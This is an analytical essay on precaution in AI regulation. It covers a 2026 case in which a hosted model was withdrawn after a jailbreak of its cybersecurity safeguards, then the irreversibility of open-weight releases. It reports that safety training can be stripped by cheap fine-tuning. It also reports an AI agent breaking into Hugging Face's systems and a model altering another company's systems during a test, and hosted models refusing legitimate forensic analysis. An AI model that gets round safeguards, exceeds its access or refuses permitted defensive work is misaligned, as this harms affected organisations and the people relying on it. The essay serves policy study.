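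Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the review's criteria questionable and objects that it labels many highly uncertain risks as "real". The treatment of disputed cases matters at least as much. A critic has to show with high confidence that there was no harm, so every unresolved case counts against the critic. If all 32 disputed risks turned out to be imaginary, and regulators had acted on each, the number of false positives would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the total. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their sorting is partly subjective, and they published the full list so that others could repeat it.

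The four accepted cases also provide little evidence about bans. In one, American officials had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return in force. In another, they required a warning label on saccharin. A third was a mass vaccination campaign. Only the fourth, food irradiation, kept a technology from people. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found fewer surviving offspring among animals that ate irradiated food. It approved few other uses until the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little, because producers could reduce contamination through better hygiene. They seem to understate the loss, since food poisoning remained common, although many shoppers avoided irradiated food even when they could buy it.

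The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign illustrates Sunstein's point. Early that year, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

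One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. In Sunstein's terms, this would have bought an option, because the government would have paid for the doses but avoided the injuries. Other officials thought that distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill, so the option would not have been worth buying. If the flu had returned, they might have been right.

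Even a reliable count of false alarms would not show whether regulators are too cautious. In an analysis that the National Academies describe, the economist Talbot Page treated the problem as one of balancing the costs of two errors, false positives and false negatives. If missing a real danger costs *L* and restricting something harmless costs *C*, a regulator should restrict when the probability of danger exceeds

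$$\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

When *L* is 19 times *C*, the threshold is 5%. If a regulator restricted a hundred unrelated products, each with a 6% chance of being dangerous, about 94 of them would turn out to be safe, but each restriction would still have been the right decision because 6% is above the threshold. Very few false alarms could therefore mean that regulators wait too long, which Hansen and Tickner suggest as one explanation for their result.

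The nitrites case shows that regulators sometimes have a better choice than banning a product or leaving it unchanged. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so a ban would have traded one danger for another. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. But the regulators had the advantage of knowing which reaction to block and being able to measure whether they had succeeded.

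### Positions on AI

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends permission by default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. This reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. However, Thierer accepts that some precaution may be necessary when a threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His disagreement with Sunstein's second principle is therefore mainly about whether the harm must be immediate, which matters for AI because the most serious harms people fear have not yet happened.

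The investor Marc Andreessen allows no such exception in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that people will die if AI is slowed down, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This is the drug-lag argument applied to a whole technology, and it is a fair reply to anyone who treats a ban as harmless. But Andreessen counts only the lives that AI might save. Applied consistently, his reasoning would also include the deaths that AI might cause, and it would not automatically favour speed.

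Other authors want precaution specifically for catastrophic AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle by name in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which warns that people could lose control of highly capable AI agents. They respond to the objection about lost benefits by proposing a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. If it worked, society could give up the most dangerous systems and still get much of the help with research. How much society would lose under a ban therefore depends partly on whether such a substitute can do the same work.

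The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. This is the strong form of the principle because it puts the burden of proof on developers, but it covers only superintelligence, not every risky activity. It also includes Applegate's fourth element, revisiting the decision, although a ban that ends only with a consensus could last indefinitely, and its own irreversible losses would grow the longer it lasted.

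Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose restrictions of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They recommend resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. For example, they would counter AI-written phishing emails with email filters and other defences that protect the recipient, because a request for a persuasive message often contains no sign of whether its purpose is criminal.

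They also argue that restriction can make society less safe. Nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can build or obtain powerful models, is hard to enforce as the knowledge spreads and costs fall. If it succeeded, a few companies would control the technology, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who depended on it. This is a specific form of Sunstein's objection that precautions create new risks. The argument is strong against limiting who may have capable models in general. It is much weaker against banning one harmful use, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, because that would leave the rest of the market as open as before.

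The main objection to resilience is that it depends on surviving the first failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that with superintelligence there would be no second attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Yudkowsky and Soares misunderstand how AI gains power, and that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Both sides can accept Page's threshold and still disagree, because they estimate the probability of catastrophe and what would be lost by restricting AI very differently.

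## Claude Fable 5: a hosted model withdrawn and restored in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, and Fable 5 was back in under three weeks. Anthropic hosted both models and still controlled their weights, so the case is a good test of how much of a release a provider can undo under those conditions.

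### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and refused many requests related to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on Fable 5's safeguards.

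On 12 June the White House called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and demanded that it disable both models within about 90 minutes, according to reports collected in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). A formal order from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

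The order left Americans free to use the models, but it took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for everyone. They were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

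### Whether Fable 5 was dangerous

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that they turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. eWeek reports that the National Security Agency checked Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control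 office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic's main objection was that people could get the same results with other models. In its tests, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with substitutes. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep this capability from attackers, and nobody could have withdrawn the downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7.

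However, the tests cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Officials may have worried more about what someone could obtain with a better jailbreak, because the same safeguards blocked access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which by Anthropic's own account no other model matched. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a small breach suggested that a large one was likely.

Anthropic thinks it was not. It deliberately sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the jailbreak got only into that margin. Before the launch, testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually. Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is better supported than the government's, because Anthropic named the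 models it compared, while the government had still not publicly explained its concern almost two weeks after the order. Neither account shows how close anyone was to a more serious bypass.

One argument for the order holds even if the government was wrong about the jailbreak. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless considers it the cautious choice to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This option-value argument is more persuasive for a suspension than for a permanent ban. A false alarm that lasts a few weeks does much less damage than one that lasts for years, so a lower probability of serious harm is enough to justify a suspension. But Lutnick's letter set no end date, so nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would be short. Pausing one model also adds little safety if attackers can use another.

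### How access returned

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first, but only for organisations the government had approved.

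The exemption for Anthropic's staff came two weeks late. Rozenshtein had warned soon after the order that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day for users worldwide. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that his conditions included a requirement that Anthropic proactively look for security risks and address them. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

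The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests in place of Fable 5. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, which makes the restored model slightly less useful.

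The 99% figure covers one known technique. As Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out, the underlying ability is still in the model, and a filter tuned to one technique does not stop techniques that nobody has found yet. It is hard to see how this fix alone could have made an unacceptable model acceptable. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named the same centre when lawmakers asked who in the department assesses such risks. If Anthropic reports the centre's view accurately, the original order is harder to justify.

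Because the models were hosted, Anthropic could apply the fix, a classifier, to every user's requests as soon as it was ready. Turning the models back on took only a day, so most of the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal went on reviewing evidence, building the fix and negotiating with officials.

### What the shutdown could not undo

Less than seven hours after the letter arrived, nobody could send a request to either model. A hosted model can be cut off at the provider's servers, which made them a very effective chokepoint in this case. The R Street Institute argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of equipment that inspectors can track. That argument is stronger for the wider supply of AI, because the order had no effect on models that other companies ran or had already published.

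Users kept anything Fable 5 had written for them between 9 and 12 June. If a criminal had used it to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal would still have known about the flaw after the shutdown, and the bank would still have needed to fix it. There is no public evidence that this happened. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It had also required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and those records could help it trace misuse after a shutdown.

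While Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, scored highest of any accessible model on a test of multi-week tasks, according to Tom's Hardware. About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2 took Fable 5's place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*).

This complaint partly conflicts with Anthropic's, because if other models could do the same security work, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. This complaint is most convincing for Mythos 5, whose withdrawal took from approved defenders abilities that attackers could not get from any public model.

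### What it cost customers

Customers had no notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find and then disable or reroute every internal tool that might call the models, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. Before switching to a substitute, a company might also have to check it against its contracts, data rules and industry regulations. This work can take much longer than changing a model's name in a program. The law firm Steptoe advised companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model.

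The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain competitive ground lost during the suspension. Its complaint described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

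Legion is right that restoring access does not return lost working time. Its term "existential" is harder to accept, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Anthropic's older models still worked, and any competitor that used Fable 5 lost it on the same evening. The early date probably limited the damage for most customers, who had had little time to build anything around the model. The same order a year after launch would have been much more disruptive.

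The shutdown also interrupted safety work. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Its independent testing could have helped show whether the government concern behind the shutdown was justified.

The withdrawal also hurt Anthropic. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it warned investors that such government actions could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in paid subscriptions until 22 June. After restoring the model, the company included it until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, which made up for some of the lost time.

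### The legal criticism

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter can take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

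Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied worldwide, to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Russian intelligence officer, and critics find it odd to base such a restriction on a rule about particular countries.

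A more basic question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, never the weights or source code. Companies have taken the bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

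The department could reply that foreign rivals can use distillation to copy some of Fable 5's abilities, so part of the technology does leave the country. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks particular outputs, such as instructions useful for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would better support controlling dangerous answers than banning all foreign use, but the letter covered the models as a whole.

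Hosting creates a legal difficulty because export law mainly regulates transfers. A government that lets a machine or a blueprint leave the country may never get it back. There is less reason to require permission in advance for a hosted model, because its provider can still withdraw it.

Four House members from both parties also objected to the process. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the order, and whether open-weight models had the same capability. They also asked whether the department had skipped an interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology. Kessler told the July hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that the department could issue this kind of letter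 without one.

The secrecy made it harder to rule out a political motive. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's separate decision to remove Claude from military work. Rozenshtein also cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but says it should do so through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

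Kessler pointed to a June executive order on voluntary testing before release as the route for future models. According to S&P Global, he added that developers who ignore it now know his bureau can restrict their models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar restrictions could come again.

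## Open weights: a release that cannot be withdrawn

On 27 July 2026, less than a month after Anthropic switched Fable 5 back on, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which it described as approaching Fable in performance. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot calls it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot had launched K3 in mid-July as a hosted model, which it could still have withdrawn during the roughly ten days before it published the weights. After that, developers could download, fine-tune and deploy K3 themselves, as Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

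Moonshot had a commercial reason to give up control. Demand for K3 exceeded the company's computing capacity, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch. Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. In November the company also published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

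### Why a developer loses control all at once

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor, filter or withdraw the model, because all three require users' requests to pass through the developer's servers. Tse and colleagues add that the developer also loses the ability to trace a particular misuse to its source. The developer can publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it.

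Losing these powers together is worse than losing any one of them. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic could take the model offline and apply a new filter to every user. Moonshot can do neither for downloaded copies of K3. Any safeguards inside the weights have to work from the day of release, against people who can experiment unmonitored for as long as they like.

The usual safeguards do not last long. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. Only one person has to do this, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues note that users can also weaken the safeguards accidentally by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

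The developer still has its legal rights after release, and its licence can forbid certain uses of the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such terms are enforceable. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set a lower threshold for concern about a dangerous capability if they plan to publish the weights. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models itself.

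### What hosts and cloud companies can still restrict

People usually download open models from sites such as Hugging Face, or use them on cloud servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that a US ban could reach all of these companies. The lawyer Joe Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

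Cloud companies can restrict access to K3 unusually easily because it is so large. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Few people or small organisations own that much hardware, so most of them could not use K3 if cloud companies refused to host it. By contrast, the smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

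Hosts would also have to recognise modified copies. According to Just Security, people have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ban on one named file would miss most of the models derived from it.

Blocking a model at these companies is therefore a partial withdrawal. In the worked example, a partial withdrawal had to remove a larger share of use when the harm was larger. The example assumed that harm falls in proportion to use, but with open weights it probably falls more slowly, because law-abiding companies would stop using the model first, while criminals and foreign intelligence services would have the most reason to keep a copy.

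MacCarthy answers that gun bans help even though some criminals stay armed. The comparison works for casual misuse, since many people will not look for an illegal model. It works less well for a harm that one determined attacker could cause, because weights are easy to copy and the attacker needs only one copy. MacCarthy accepts that US law cannot easily reach offshore hosts, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on a narrow list of dangers, including biological weapons.

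### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer would need much less control after release if the published model had never learned the dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text on hazardous biology out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full data, and compared them on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored far lower on these questions and performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

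O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards had been added after training.

The protection is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues say that the amount of fine-tuning it withstands is not very large, and that anyone who can do a little fine-tuning can probably do more. They think getting good data could be harder for an attacker. A filtered model can also use dangerous information placed in its prompt, and none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. Filtering seems to suit precise scientific knowledge but not general tendencies, so it would do little to stop a model from writing abusive messages.

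Later experiments have improved on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) periodically trained a model to get worse at the unwanted subject while it was learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. In a model with about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to recover the missing knowledge, and the advantage grew with model size. But the attacker still needed only about two million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train the model.

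Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, stored knowledge of each hazardous subject in a separate module that the developer can remove. In models of up to five billion parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and it resisted limited attempts to restore the knowledge. They designed the method so that a provider could give trusted users more capabilities than the public. A developer might also publish the weights without the hazardous modules and keep those modules on its own servers. This would preserve some option value, because the developer could still publish a module later.

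The evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones people worry about. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering also works in models trained on protein sequences, but still calls robust safeguards for open weights an unsolved problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models, if released with open weights, might enable acute misuse even with safeguards.

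Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it for biology and for cyberattacks, as a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing might. The altered model almost never refused a request. It scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on all the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

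This is the right kind of test for an irreversible release, because it examines what people could turn the model into and not only how it behaves on the day of publication. However, it can only use the methods available at the time, and a published model stays available while attackers' tools and data improve. The worst result in the laboratory is therefore a lower bound on what somebody may eventually do with the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, even in 2025, they may not have drawn out its full abilities.

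### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models tend to reach a given ability some months after closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, as Commey reports. The institute's internal tests in 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An older Epoch estimate, which Bengio and colleagues cite, was about a year across a wide range of tests.

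Restricting closed models can delay public access to their abilities by roughly the length of this gap. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so if open models trail by four to seven months, an equally able one should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A permanent ban on Fable 5 would therefore have delayed public access to its abilities by a few months and then achieved little. This case resembles the version of the worked example with a rival supplier, except that the rival is almost certain to arrive and only the date is unknown.

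A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it, for example to repair software before attackers get a model that finds the flaws. The length of the gap can also change. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones partly by distilling American models on an industrial scale. If he is right, limiting access to a hosted model could also lengthen the gap.

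Commey cautions that the gap between release dates does not measure how long any particular attacker must wait. An attacker may lack the hardware for K3, or may steal a closed model and not wait at all. Price also matters, because an attacker with a slightly weaker but cheaper model may be able to afford many more attempts. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long run on a simulated computer network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the latter two being open models.

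### The July 2026 dispute

K3's launch set off a debate over banning Chinese open models, as Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering a trade blacklisting of Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was apparently considering export restrictions on its own open models.

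More than 230 companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

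An incident that same month supports the argument about defenders. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. A self-hosted model can therefore be valuable in an emergency, though Commey notes that a defender could keep one privately without anyone publishing it.

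The signatories' case is weakest where they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule can be sensible for a hosted model, because the provider can act once the harm appears. But harm from an open-weight model may be demonstrated only after release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement that the company published on 27 July, Amodei denied that it had ever advocated one. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would not stop misuse, because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

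Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. Defenders would then have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment, which he expects to take years even in the best case. A software company, by contrast, can send its users a fix over the internet.

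The difference in speed is real, so we can infer little about biology from evidence about open models in cybersecurity. It is less clear how close any model is to the danger Amodei describes. The altered gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but that was a 2025 model. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry and wants tests to settle the question.

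The accusation of self-interest has some basis in economics, but it applies to both sides and doesn't settle which is right. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access earns money from restriction whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. But a company can also profit from too much openness if the harm from misuse falls on other people, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

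A more serious problem is that Amodei does not explain what should happen to a model that fails his proposed tests. MacCarthy, who also opposes a general ban on open models, argues that reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail. Open weights would have to be tested before publication, so mandatory testing would amount to a conditional ban. Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

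### Marginal risk and the federal exemption

US policy in the summer of 2026 went the other way. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary programme to review AI models for safety apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and Chinese. He cites Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1, which accessed the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the same testing.

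Irreversibility makes the exemption harder to defend, because the government would review models that their providers can withdraw but not open models, which nobody can withdraw. Defenders of the exemption say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, which is a good objection to tests that only check whether the model refuses. It does not apply to tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which began by removing the safeguards.

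A better defence relies on marginal risk. If people can already download K3, then releasing an equally capable American open model adds little danger, and reviewing it would mostly slow American developers down. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it advised the government to prepare to act as capabilities grew.

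Used alone, a marginal risk test can let many small increases in risk add up to a large one, which matters especially for open weights. Suppose a regulator allows any release that is no more than 10% more capable than the best open model already available. If each new model is 5% better than the last, every one passes, and after 15 releases the best open model is twice as capable. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and nobody can lower it again by withdrawing a model. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

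### Whom withholding delays

Marginal risk also depends on who uses the model. A foreign intelligence service may be able to get a similar model elsewhere, while a volunteer software maintainer may not. Commey builds an economic model around this difference, with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; defenders, such as software maintainers; and opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

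Suppose a laboratory withholds its model. Each group then has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute, whether by theft, distillation or a competitor's release. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. He then measures how much time each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less:

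$$A = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda+\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the discount rate. Since $A$ rises with λ, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

The same rates determine the effect of publishing. After *t* years of withholding, a share $e^{-\lambda t}$ of a group would still lack a substitute, and immediate release makes a difference only to these people. With the starting values, they are about 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders after one year, so release helps defenders more if the model is equally useful to both groups. When Commey makes defenders the faster group, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

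Opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. Faster adversaries are therefore not enough to justify publication. Commey adds up the benefits of each policy over time, subtracts the harm, and then subtracts a separate one-time penalty for losses that occur because nobody can recall the copies. This penalty excludes ordinary misuse.

The separate irreversible cost can determine whether publishing is better even when withholding does not slow adversaries at all. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, publishing is better only if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus the extra opportunistic misuse, exceeds $\rho$ times the irreversible cost. With Commey's starting values of 0.35 and 0.38, the net gain must exceed about 0.13 a year on his scale.

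Commey compares four release policies. The table gives each policy's score with his starting values, where less negative is better. It also shows how often each policy came first when he varied 13 of the model's inputs across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Score | Came first |
|---|---|---|---|
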